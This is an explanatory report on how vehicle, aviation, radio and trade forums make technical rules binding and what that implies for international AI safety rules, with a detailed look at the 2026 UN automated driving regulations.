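# Technical harmonization forums as a route to binding international AI safety rules

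## What technical harmonization forums do and why they are proposed for AI

A technical harmonization forum is a standing international body in which governments agree on detailed technical rules for a class of products or services. The rules tend to be narrow and numerous, covering matters such as how bright a car's headlamp may be, how an airliner's crew should report its position, and which frequencies a satellite may use. Governments then put the rules into national law, and in some fields they promise to admit products that another member has approved. Three forums with long records are the UN World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva (WP.29, after its old committee number), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

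Some researchers and companies see such bodies as a template for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names ICAO as one of the precedents for an organization that would set international safety standards for advanced AI and help countries implement them. The paper deals with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier AI. Microsoft's 2024 book of case studies, *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, also draws lessons from civil aviation, along with nuclear power and finance.

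### One headlamp, several kinds of rule

Suppose an engineering association publishes a description of a good headlamp beam: strong enough to show a pedestrian in time, with a sharp upper edge so that it does not dazzle oncoming drivers. A lamp maker may follow the document or ignore it. That is a standard. If a government writes the same beam into law, it becomes a technical regulation. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* draws the line in just this place: compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory, and compliance with a standard is not. The practical difference shows at the border. As the Lao Trade Portal's *Technical Regulations* page explains to importers, goods that fail a technical regulation may not enter the market, while goods that merely depart from a standard may. (A standard can still become compulsory by the back door, if a law or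 a contract requires it.)

The trade agreement's definitions cover products but not services. A headlamp is clearly a product, but it is much less clear whether an AI model that customers use over the internet is a product or a service.

A government also needs a way to check whether a lamp meets the rule. Under type approval, the maker submits the design before sale, a laboratory tests samples, and a government authority decides whether the design passes. The maker then certifies that each lamp it produces matches the approved design. Under self-certification, the maker tests the lamp, declares that it complies and starts selling it, and the authority may later buy lamps on the market and check them. The European Union and Japan use type approval, while the United States uses self-certification. Neither system is inherently stricter, since both can enforce the same beam requirements, but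 under self-certification more noncompliant lamps may be on the road before the government checks.

Two countries can have identical headlamp regulations and still each insist on running their own tests, so the maker pays for the same tests twice. Mutual recognition is a duty to accept the other country's approval or test results without repeating the tests. WP.29 administers one treaty that contains this duty and one that does not. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that applies a given UN Regulation must accept type approvals from every other country applying it. A lamp with a Dutch approval can therefore go on sale in Japan with no new test, as long as both countries apply the relevant regulation. Approved lamps are marked with the letter E and a number for the approving country, such as 1 for Germany or 4 for the Netherlands. Cambodia, which joined in February 2026, received 70, according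 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of proposals adopted during the 197th (November 2025) session* (2026). Under the 1998 Agreement, governments also write rules together, called global technical regulations, but each government decides whether to adopt them and none has to accept another's approvals.

The split follows the two ways of checking lamps. Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level*, a European overview of vehicle rules, says there are two frameworks because some countries self-certify and others approve types. But self-certifying countries can also join the 1958 Agreement, and South Korea has done so.

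### Vehicles, aircraft and radio

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) set up WP.29, its forum on vehicle regulations, in 1952. A car built to one country's rules on brakes and lamps could fail the next country's, which hindered trade. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations*, the 1958 Agreement began as a common approval procedure to ease trade within Europe. Any UN member state may now take part in the forum, as may regional bodies such as the European Union. The 1958 Agreement had 62 parties in March 2026, including Japan, Australia, South Africa and Nigeria, while the United States and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement. The forum's handbook, UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), describes a rather modest schedule of about 55 meeting days a year: three sessions of the forum itself and two meetings for each of six specialist working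 parties, which prepare the texts. Manufacturers' associations and other non-governmental groups supply data and draft proposals, but only governments vote.

ICAO was created by the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in 1944. It began work in 1947 and now has 193 member states. Every international flight enters a country that did not inspect the aircraft, license the crew or choose the radio procedures, and airlines could hardly operate if each stop required a fresh inspection. ICAO's rules therefore cover areas including airworthiness, crew licensing and air traffic control. According to Microsoft's account of the chapter by the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, government and industry experts develop the rules together, but enforcement is mainly domestic, and the incentives to comply are strong for both economic and safety reasons.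 ICAO uses the term "Standards" for provisions that a state must either follow or formally tell ICAO it departs from, so they are closer to technical regulations than to standards in the trade-law sense.

The ITU is the oldest of the three. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, when clerks at some frontiers had to write out each telegram and hand it across to the next country's network. Radio was a harder problem because a transmitter in one country can drown out receivers in another, and the signal can't be stopped at the border. States agreed on the first international radio convention in Berlin in 1906. The ITU today has 194 member states, and companies and universities take part without a vote. Its Radio Regulations, which divide the spectrum among uses, are a binding treaty, but its many technical recommendations for telecommunications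 networks are voluntary. It has also worked on AI for some years, mainly by convening discussion through its AI for Good programme.

These three problems differ in whether a state can protect itself by refusing access. A car exporter wants access to another state's market, which that state can refuse, but radio interference does harm without anyone's permission. Advanced AI partly resembles both, because a state can refuse a foreign AI system access to its market and may still be harmed by it.

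### The case for using the model

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for making AI rules internationally. First, inconsistent national rules may slow the spread of a useful technology, because developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose regulations do not suit them. Second, a country cannot protect itself through domestic regulation alone, because people can use AI products from other countries, and the effects of accidents and misuse, such as a cyberattack that a model helped to write, can also cross borders. Both reasons apply to almost any international arrangement, so the argument for a technical forum in particular depends on how these bodies work.

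Probably the best feature of this system is that the parties can update technical rules without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. Governments have revised the text of the 1958 Agreement only three times, in 1967, 1995 and 2017. By 2019 they had added 149 UN Regulations to it, which they amended as lamps, brakes and engines changed. The parties vote on these changes under the existing treaty. A paper from the Council of the EU for the June 2026 session alone lists proposed changes to UN Regulations 10, 11, 12, 13, 13-H, 14 and many others. Methods for testing AI models change far faster than methods for testing lamps, and a treaty with the tests written into its main text would be obsolete before it took effect.

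The obligations are also specific. The 1958 Agreement requires every UN Regulation to contain technical requirements, the test methods for showing that a product meets them and the conditions for granting approval. If a manufacturer and an inspector disagree about whether a headlamp complies, they can test it. Much of what governments have agreed on AI so far is as general as saying that systems should be "trustworthy", for which there is no comparable test.

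Market access also gives industry a commercial reason to want common rules and to help write them. A country that applies a UN Regulation can reject products that do not conform to it, and a maker that does conform gains many markets with one approval. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes the same motive in 2026, when manufacturers feared that self-driving vehicles developed for one market could be blocked from others. An AI developer that wants customers in Europe, Japan and Brazil would presumably have a similar incentive. The strength of that incentive is uncertain because it depends on the importing state's ability to keep a product out, and a model that can be downloaded may be harder to block than headlamps shipped in containers.

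The last argument is that some of the expertise already exists. In 2018, WP.29 turned its working party on brakes into one on automated and connected vehicles, which has since handled cyber security, software updates and rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted the automated driving rules in June 2026. WP.29's regulations increasingly call for audits of a manufacturer's processes as well as measurements of the product. Because of this change, Germany's representative proposed new qualifications for testing bodies in March 2026, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs. This experience of regulating software is limited to cars, though, and a specialist in braking distances has no special insight into whether a language model would help someone make a pathogen.

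There are several doubts about using technical harmonization forums for AI. The same model may tutor a child and write code for a bank, so an authority may have no fixed product with a fixed use to approve. A model may also be dangerous before it is sold, while its developer is training it or using it internally, or if someone steals it, and a rule that applies at the point of sale would come too late. The great powers may stay out, and Ho and colleagues list giving states a reason to take part among the main challenges for such an organization. Even with an easy amendment procedure, the rules may become outdated too quickly if models' capabilities change more between two sessions than a committee can keep up with.

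### Binding international law on AI at the end of 2026

Very little binding international law on AI exists. The only general treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which is meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. A year later, 16 countries and the European Union had signed, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China.

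The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and at least three more months pass, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page still showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member state. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention could not become binding before April 2027.

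Even once in force, the convention would leave most of a safety regulator's work undone. It sets out principles, including transparency, accountability and reliability, but contains no tests, thresholds or approval procedure. It does not cover national defence. For private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, each party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or address the risks from their activities through other appropriate measures. The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations on this point. Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union said it would apply the principles through its AI Act. That act is binding and detailed, but it covers only the EU market, and the new UN rules on automated driving cover only one use of AI.

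EU politicians have shown interest in going further. On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Later that month, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described Brussels as interested in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

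### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who wants to build a technical forum for AI safety, or to judge a proposal for one, first has to ask whether a rule binds a state because a majority voted for it, because that state accepted it, or only once the national legislature has acted. The next question is whether anyone can write a testable safety rule for a system that learned its behaviour from data, as vehicle regulators have now tried to do for automated driving. If so, because a general-purpose model has no single use, the remaining question is whether an authority would approve the model, each product that contains it, or the developer's way of working.

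One country can accept another's approval only if both know what it covers, so that has to be settled first. The designer must then decide when such acceptance is safe, and what to do about countries that never adopt the rules, some of which may be home to the leading developers. Governments that do adopt the rules may fail to enforce them, and somebody has to be able to find out and respond. The rules will also need updating faster than any existing forum has had to update its own. All these issues need to be considered before asking whether WP.29, ICAO, the ITU or some other existing body could take the work on, or whether states would have to create a new one.

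## Choosing how a technical rule becomes binding

On 24 June 2026, governments at WP.29 voted twice on the same safety rules for automated driving systems (ADS), once under the 1958 Agreement and once under the 1998 Agreement. ADS are hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. More than half of the 1958 parties took part in their vote and approved the rules unanimously, CTV News reported. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, approved them under the 1998 Agreement. Once the rules take effect, the 1958 parties will have to admit each other's approved vehicles unless they opt out, whereas the 1998 parties that voted yes have only promised to put the rules through their own lawmaking procedures and may still reject them.

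Someone designing an AI forum would face the same choice, with further options from aviation, radio and trade law.

### The 1958 Agreement: silence counts as consent

A draft regulation goes from its working party to an administrative committee made up of all parties to the treaty. The European Commission's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* (2015) contains the current treaty text, Revision 3. Each country has one vote, and the EU's representative can cast the votes of all 27 member states. At least half the parties must be present, and a new regulation needs the support of four-fifths of those present and voting.

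After a successful vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies all the parties, which then have six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force for every party that has neither objected nor announced that it will not apply the regulation from that date, so a government that does nothing is bound. The ADS rules are now at this stage. The United Nations (2026) sent them out as draft UN Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, so parties can object until the end of January 2027.

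A country can also opt out of regulations when it joins. United Nations' *Cambodia* (2026) records a declaration that no regulation will bind the country until further notice. Mongolia made no such declaration, so, according to United Nations' *Mongolia* (2026), all the regulations annexed to the agreement entered into force for it on 28 June 2026. Many countries accept only a few regulations at first. Japan accepted five when it joined in 1998. A party can accept another regulation at any time, effective 60 days after it gives notice, and can drop one with a year's notice.

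Governments have less freedom to refuse an amendment than a new regulation. Only the parties that apply a regulation vote on amending it, again by four-fifths, and the amendment then fails only if more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If it passes, it binds all of them, including those that voted against it. A government that rejects the amendment can only give a year's notice to leave the whole regulation, and during that year it must still accept approvals under the versions that applied to it when it gave notice. For AI this may matter more than the first vote, because the tests would change so often. A government that signed up to a rule on testing models for help with cyberattacks would also be accepting later amendments that it might vote against.

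A party that applies a UN Regulation must accept other parties' approvals under its latest version, but it does not have to make the regulation compulsory. Parties may replace their national rules with the UN requirements, but they "are not bound by the Agreement to do so". For example, a country whose own braking rule is weaker than the UN one must admit cars with a UN approval once it applies the UN Regulation, but it may still admit cars that meet only the national rule. The UN rule becomes a minimum only if domestic law makes it one. EU law does this for many regulations, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) notes that UN Regulations have replaced more than 50 EU directives.

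The duty to admit approved products is enough for exporters, but it leaves a serious gap for AI safety. A treaty copied from the 1958 Agreement could oblige a government to let in an approved foreign model without obliging it to require anything of models built at home.

### Counting the votes

The number of parties depends on how one counts the EU. The United Nations' official list had 60 parties in March 2026: the EU, 24 of its member states and 35 other countries. WP.29's own records for that month have 62, which matches the number of votes, with 27 for the EU and one for each of the 35 other countries. The EU's 27 votes include those for Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which never joined separately. Cambodia and Mongolia have since joined, bringing the official list to 62 parties and the votes to 64.

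Many of those votes go unused. GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2026) reports that 35 of the 62 parties were present for a March 2026 vote on the rules for testing bodies, and all 35 voted in favour. The figures were the same for an amendment to UN Regulation No. 177 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the EU cast all 27 of its votes, only eight other countries voted.

The EU has 27 of the 35 votes, or 77 percent. Until 2017 a regulation needed only two-thirds, or 24 votes, so the EU could have passed one against the other eight. The threshold is now four-fifths, or 28 votes, which leaves the EU one vote short.

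| Votes cast | EU's 27 as a share | Needed under two-thirds | Needed under four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 82% | 22 | 27 |
| 35 | 77% | 24 | 28 |
| 40 | 68% | 27 | 32 |
| 64 | 42% | 43 | 52 |

The higher threshold protects the other countries only if enough of them attend. The quorum is now 32, and if only 33 votes are cast, the EU can still pass a regulation alone. The EU can also still block a regulation, as it could under the old rule, because the 37 other countries together have only 58 percent of the votes.

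Unlike the vote at a session, the six-month objection period includes the parties that did not attend. One-fifth of 64 is 12.8, so 13 objections block a regulation, the same number as when there were 62 votes. The EU could do this alone, while the other countries would need 13 of their 37 to object in time. At a session like the one in March 2026, eight votes against would have been enough to stop a new regulation, so a government that wants to block one is better off attending.

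In November 2014, Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Russia proposed raising the majority needed to adopt UN Regulations from two-thirds to four-fifths. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to increase the majority threshold for adoption of UN Regulation texts* (2014) described the two-thirds majority as "achievable by the EU vote alone". Japan had already told the forum that several Asian parties and some prospective members also preferred four-fifths. The EU could have blocked the change, since a single objection is enough to stop an amendment to the treaty itself, but it agreed because it wanted more countries to join. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of Revision 3* (2015), Commission staff expected a higher threshold to make India, China, the Southeast Asian countries and even Brazil much more likely to join.

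India, China and Brazil have still not joined. The Philippines, Viet Nam and Cambodia have joined since the revision took effect, but it's not clear that the voting rule was the reason, and Viet Nam and Cambodia accepted none of the existing regulations when they joined. India had told WP.29 in 2014 that it would ideally prefer consensus. It also wanted, among other things, to choose whether to accept newer versions of a regulation, a choice that four-fifths voting does not give it.

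An AI forum with one vote per country would have this problem from the start. The EU, which wants other countries to follow its AI Act, would have 27 votes, while the United States and China would have one each.

### The 1998 Agreement: a duty to decide

Under UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), any party that is present and voting can stop a global technical regulation by objecting. The objector must explain itself in writing within 60 days or the objection counts as a vote in favour, which is a small deterrent to casual vetoes.

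Once a regulation has passed, each party that voted for it must submit it to its own rulemaking process and try to reach a final decision quickly. A party that adopts the regulation tells the UN when it will begin to apply it. A party that decides against adoption has 60 days to say so and give its reasons. A party that is still undecided after a year must report what it has done so far and when it expects to decide, then report again each year until it does. A party that has adopted the regulation can still repeal or change its version if it first gives notice of its reasons.

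These duties apply only to the parties that voted yes. A government that abstains or is absent doesn't block the regulation and has no duties under these provisions. Every party may also keep its own stricter rules.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) documents a January 2026 meeting at which the American representative announced that the United States intended to publish the draft ADS rules for public comment. This is an ordinary step in American rulemaking, after which the agency in charge may adopt a different rule or none. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft but with additional and more detailed provisions. For both countries, then, the global text is closer to a model for national law than to binding law.

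The European Commission makes a similar distinction when it explains the two treaties to EU governments. It says that UN Regulations bind the EU under international law, but only that global technical regulations can decisively influence EU legislation.

This arrangement makes consensus among rivals much easier to reach, even if it looks weak, because nobody has to give up the final decision. The United States and China both voted for a detailed safety rule on a type of AI system, probably in part because a yes vote committed them to little. However, every later amendment also needs consensus and then has to go through each country's rulemaking again.

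### ICAO: comply or declare a difference

In aviation, a small elected body makes rules for nearly every country. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards for that purpose. Expert panels draft a standard, a technical commission reviews it and member states comment. ICAO's Council then votes, and Article 90 requires two-thirds of its members to approve. According to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026), the Council is about to grow from 36 to 40 members, which will raise the number of votes needed from 24 to 27.

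The standard then goes to all 193 member states, which normally have at least three months to register disapproval. It takes a majority of them, 97 states, to stop it, so in principle 27 governments can make a rule for all 193.

States tolerate this because of Article 38. A government that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or that considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO immediately of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When ICAO amends a standard, a government that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO passes the information on to all the other states. Nobody has to approve the government's reasons, and there is no limit on the number of differences it may declare. (The exception is the high seas, where no state makes the rules. There ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone, with no right to differ.)

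A government that declares a difference because its own standard is lower than ICAO's gives other countries grounds to turn away its aircraft or pilots. Under Article 33, states must recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

ICAO's approach suits a safety rule better than the 1958 Agreement's because it requires a government to bring its own regulations up to the standard or declare that they differ. It is also stricter with governments that do nothing. An ICAO member that neither changes its rules nor declares a difference is in breach of the convention, whereas a government that never makes a decision under the 1998 Agreement only has to submit an annual report.

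It is hard to get states to hand over that much power. Microsoft's book of case studies argues that formal treaty commitments were more likely to win support when ICAO was formed, at the end of the Second World War, than they are today, when overlapping formal and informal organizations compete over policy. Such a treaty is also hard to amend. In October 2016, states signed a protocol to add four seats to ICAO's Council. It needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador supplied the last on 12 June 2026.

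### The ITU: a binding treaty and voluntary recommendations

The ITU's Radio Regulations are among the legal texts that a state accepts when it joins the union. Governments revise them every three or four years at a world radiocommunication conference, where they normally decide by consensus, although the rules allow a majority vote. A state that dislikes a result can enter a reservation when it signs or persuade the conference to add a footnote giving it an exception in a particular frequency band. Here too, a government that has not stated its position within 36 months of a revision's entry into force is treated as having consented and becomes bound by it.

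Most of what the ITU publishes is voluntary Recommendations, which cover matters like video compression and the connections between telephone networks. Companies follow them because equipment that does not comply will not work with other companies' equipment.

National legislators make some Recommendations compulsory by referring to them in laws, and the radio conferences incorporate some into the Radio Regulations in the same way. A method for calculating interference, for example, can start as voluntary engineering advice and become part of a treaty. Engineers could similarly develop a test for dangerous AI capabilities as a voluntary standard, and governments could make it compulsory once they trusted it.

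The Radio Regulations protect the use of frequencies, but they do not oblige a state to accept another's approval of a transmitter. If a government correctly registers a use in the ITU's master list, other countries have to respect it when they plan their own. States have a strong reason to stay in the system, because a country that ignores the rules endangers its own radio services as well as its neighbours'. AI probably offers no comparable incentive, since skipping a safety test does not stop a developer's model from working.

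### How trade law gives voluntary standards some force

Even a voluntary standard can have legal consequences through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, if they exist or are nearly complete. It may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation has one of the aims listed in the agreement and follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that complains has to prove otherwise.

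A dispute about tinned fish shows that an international standard can constrain regulators even when no country is obliged to adopt it. The European Community reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. The international food standard allowed related species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the Community should have used the standard as a basis for its regulation.

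However, the standard has to come from a body that is open to at least all WTO members. In 2012, in a case between Mexico and the United States about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat the rules of an international dolphin programme as an international standard because new countries could join the programme only by invitation. An AI standard from a closed group such as the G7 would probably fail to qualify too. One from the ITU or the International Organization for Standardization would have a better chance.

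Both vehicle treaties fit into this system. The preamble to the 1998 Agreement names the trade agreement and describes global technical regulations as a basis for national ones.

Trade law would help AI safety less than this suggests. The duty applies only when a government decides to regulate, so a country with no AI rules does not have to adopt any. It also mainly constrains governments that want to depart from the standard, some of which may want stricter rules. They can defend a stricter rule by showing that the standard would not achieve their chosen level of safety, but they may have to argue the point first. If an online AI model legally counts as a service, the WTO's services treaty applies, and its provisions on international standards are much weaker. Enforcement has also become less certain. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, which allowed a losing government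 to stall a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

### Which form an AI rule could take

| Form | Whom a rule binds | What they must do | How to opt out | Duty to recognize approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 Agreement | Parties that have not opted out | Admit products approved under the rule | Objection or notice before it takes effect; later, one year's notice | Yes |
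| 1998 Agreement | Parties that voted for the rule | Put it through national rulemaking and report | Decline with reasons, or do not vote for it | No |
| ICAO standards | All member states | Bring national rules into line | Notify a difference | Yes, for airworthiness certificates and crew licences that meet ICAO minimums |
| ITU Radio Regulations | All member states | Keep radio use within the rules | Reservation, or an exception agreed at a conference | No, but states must respect registered frequency uses |
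| ITU Recommendations | Nobody | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to them | Not needed | No |
| Voluntary standard under WTO rules | WTO members that regulate the product | Use the standard as a basis | Argue that it is ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim | No firm duty |

Almost every form in the table gives a state some way out, so how binding a rule is depends mostly on what happens by default and what a state would lose by leaving. The clearest case of a majority overruling a minority is an amendment to a UN Regulation, and even then the minority can leave the regulation a year later. This should reassure governments that fear losing control of AI policy to a committee in Geneva, but it should also lower hopes that a treaty could hold back a country determined to go its own way.

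For AI safety alone, ICAO's form is the best of these. It covers every member by default, obliges governments to regulate their own industry, and makes departures public. But it would need a new treaty in which the leading AI powers let a council write rules for them, and there is little sign they would agree. China and the United States have stayed out of the 1958 Agreement, which requires less. They have instead accepted, for cars, a duty to consider a common text and to explain themselves if they reject it.

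The most realistic form for an AI rule is therefore probably the one WP.29 used in June 2026, with one technical text and two levels of commitment. Countries willing to go further would apply the rule under a treaty like the 1958 Agreement, which adopts rules by a four-fifths vote and lets each party decline individual rules. The treaty would also need a clause, absent from the 1958 Agreement, requiring each party that applies a rule to enforce it as a minimum on its own developers. The remaining countries would take on duties like those in the 1998 Agreement. If countries would not agree even to this, the same text could begin as a voluntary standard from a body open to all countries, and national laws could refer to it without waiting for a treaty.

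The weakness of this arrangement is that the countries most likely to choose the lighter duties include the United States and China, where most of the leading frontier AI developers are based. A duty to decide and to give reasons would put some pressure on these countries, but it would not make any developer run a test. The problem is smaller for cars, because a country that declines a rule mainly makes trade harder, and other countries can stop its unapproved vehicles at the port.

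## Writing a safety rule for a system that learns: automated driving

The two versions of the automated driving rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, differ in legal force but have largely the same technical content. They are the closest precedent so far for an international AI safety rule. An automated driving system (ADS) typically uses neural networks to recognize what is around the car and, increasingly, to decide how to respond. The networks learn this behaviour from large amounts of driving data, so nobody can tell from the code how the car will react to a cyclist carrying a ladder.

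WP.29 dealt with this by asking the manufacturer to argue that the system is safe and having an authority examine that argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

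The rules cover cars whose driver can look away on a motorway but must take over when asked, as well as vehicles with no driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). They do not cover adaptive cruise control and similar aids.

### What a manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, staff and procedures it uses to find and deal with hazards, from early design until the last vehicle is taken out of service. The system must also cover suppliers, because a fault in a sensor they provide is a fault in the car. An authority audits the system and, under the UN Regulation, certifies it as well as approving the vehicle type.

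The next step is to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the ADS may drive. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow. The manufacturer's later safety claims apply only inside this domain, and the ADS must detect when it is about to leave it. Inside the domain, the ADS must obey traffic law, avoid collisions and handle the three types of situation that Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists: normal, critical and failure scenarios.

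Testing takes place in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. A simulator can run thousands of variations on a child stepping out from behind a van, which no one could stage safely. Track tests show whether the simulator gets details such as braking distances right, and road tests turn up situations the engineers had not thought of. Because so much depends on the simulator, the manufacturer also has to show that the simulator's results are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, complained that the January 2026 draft of the GTR covered even the qualifications of individual simulation staff.

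All this evidence goes into the safety case, a structured argument that the ADS is acceptably safe in its domain. The safety case consists of claims, arguments for the claims and evidence for the arguments, along with a description of the system and its safety concept. The draft also called for an independent review of the case, though the Alliance pointed out that it did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

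The car must carry a data recorder for automated driving. One of the last changes the drafting group proposed, in May 2026, was for camera images to cover the period from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report to the authority. The American consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends. The draft's thresholds included injuries needing medical attention and damage requiring a tow truck.

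The authority itself audits the management system and assesses the test facilities, simulators and safety case. It may also run confirmatory tests, but the draft left that decision to each country.

### Judging "unreasonable risk" without a number

The January draft required an ADS to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and to be free of unreasonable risk, but it did not define either requirement numerically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with one built on explicit performance metrics.

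A manufacturer could not show before selling a car that it met a maximum rate of fatal accidents, which is one obvious metric for safety. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, the highest death rate consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence is about 3/N per mile. To show that it was no worse than the American average, the fleet would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles (3 divided by 1.2 per 100 million) without a death. After a major software update, it might have to start again. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so matching it would not make an ADS competent and careful.

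The authority instead judges whether the manufacturer has chosen a sensible comparison and met it. WP.29's draft guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may combine several methods, and no method is considered better than another. One company might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets. Another might use a mathematical model of an alert driver and show that its ADS brakes sooner.

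WP.29 has used a model of a careful driver before. The guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, its 2020 rule on automated lane keeping, assumes that a careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. An authority can test a claim based on these figures, but they describe only a few motorway situations and would not establish how long a careful driver waits before edging past a stopped bus.

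The two phrases in the draft can also conflict. Carmakers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that regulation uses different notions of safety. Suppose an ADS has far fewer crashes than human drivers but once in a million trips mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Its total risk might be reasonable, yet no careful driver would make that mistake. The authority would have to decide how much the mistake matters.

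The engineering association SAE proposed that a performance issue found in service should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared domain showed that it was one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes the proposal. It is a sensible partial answer, but someone still has to decide what frequency is too high.

The question of whose risk counts came up late, in May 2026, when an expert from the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The working party replied that an annex already described animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the decision until July.

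### One failure followed from approval to incident

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a robotaxi with nobody on board who could take over. The car could, for example, lose its forward lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, while driving at 50 km/h on a wet street at night. When something goes wrong, the rules call for the automated driving system (ADS) to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means stopping somewhere reasonable. The numbers that follow are invented, because each manufacturer would have to supply its own.

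The claim in the safety case might be that, after losing the lidar, the car will stop without unreasonable risk to anyone. The supporting argument would be that a car travelling at 50 km/h detects the failure within half a second, during which it covers 7 metres, and then brakes at 4 m/s², which takes another 24 metres. It therefore stops within 31 metres, and its cameras and radar can still detect a pedestrian 60 metres away in the rain, so it can avoid hitting anyone ahead. It also brakes gently enough, with its hazard lights on, for an attentive driver behind to stop.

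Each step needs evidence. Engineers might cut off the lidar signal in 20,000 simulated trips and count the collisions. They might then unplug the lidar on a test track and compare the real stopping distances with the simulated ones. Road data would show how well the cameras detect pedestrians in the rain, and the supplier's records would show how often the lidar fails.

The authority looks for gaps in the evidence. The simulated trips may have included few cyclists riding close behind the car, or the pedestrians in the camera data may have mostly worn light clothing. A fault that disables the lidar, such as a power failure, might also disable the radar, which would invalidate the argument. The authority can ask for more work, or run its own track test and disconnect the lidar at a moment the manufacturer did not choose. If it is still not convinced, it refuses approval.

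Suppose that a year after approval, the lidar on one of these cars fails and the car keeps driving through a junction. The manufacturer has to report this even if nobody is hurt, because reportable occurrences include failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. The data recorder should help show whether the car missed the fault or detected it and failed to stop. Either way, the event contradicts a claim in the safety case. The manufacturer has to investigate and correct the problem, and the authority has grounds to reopen the case and, if necessary, withdraw the approval.

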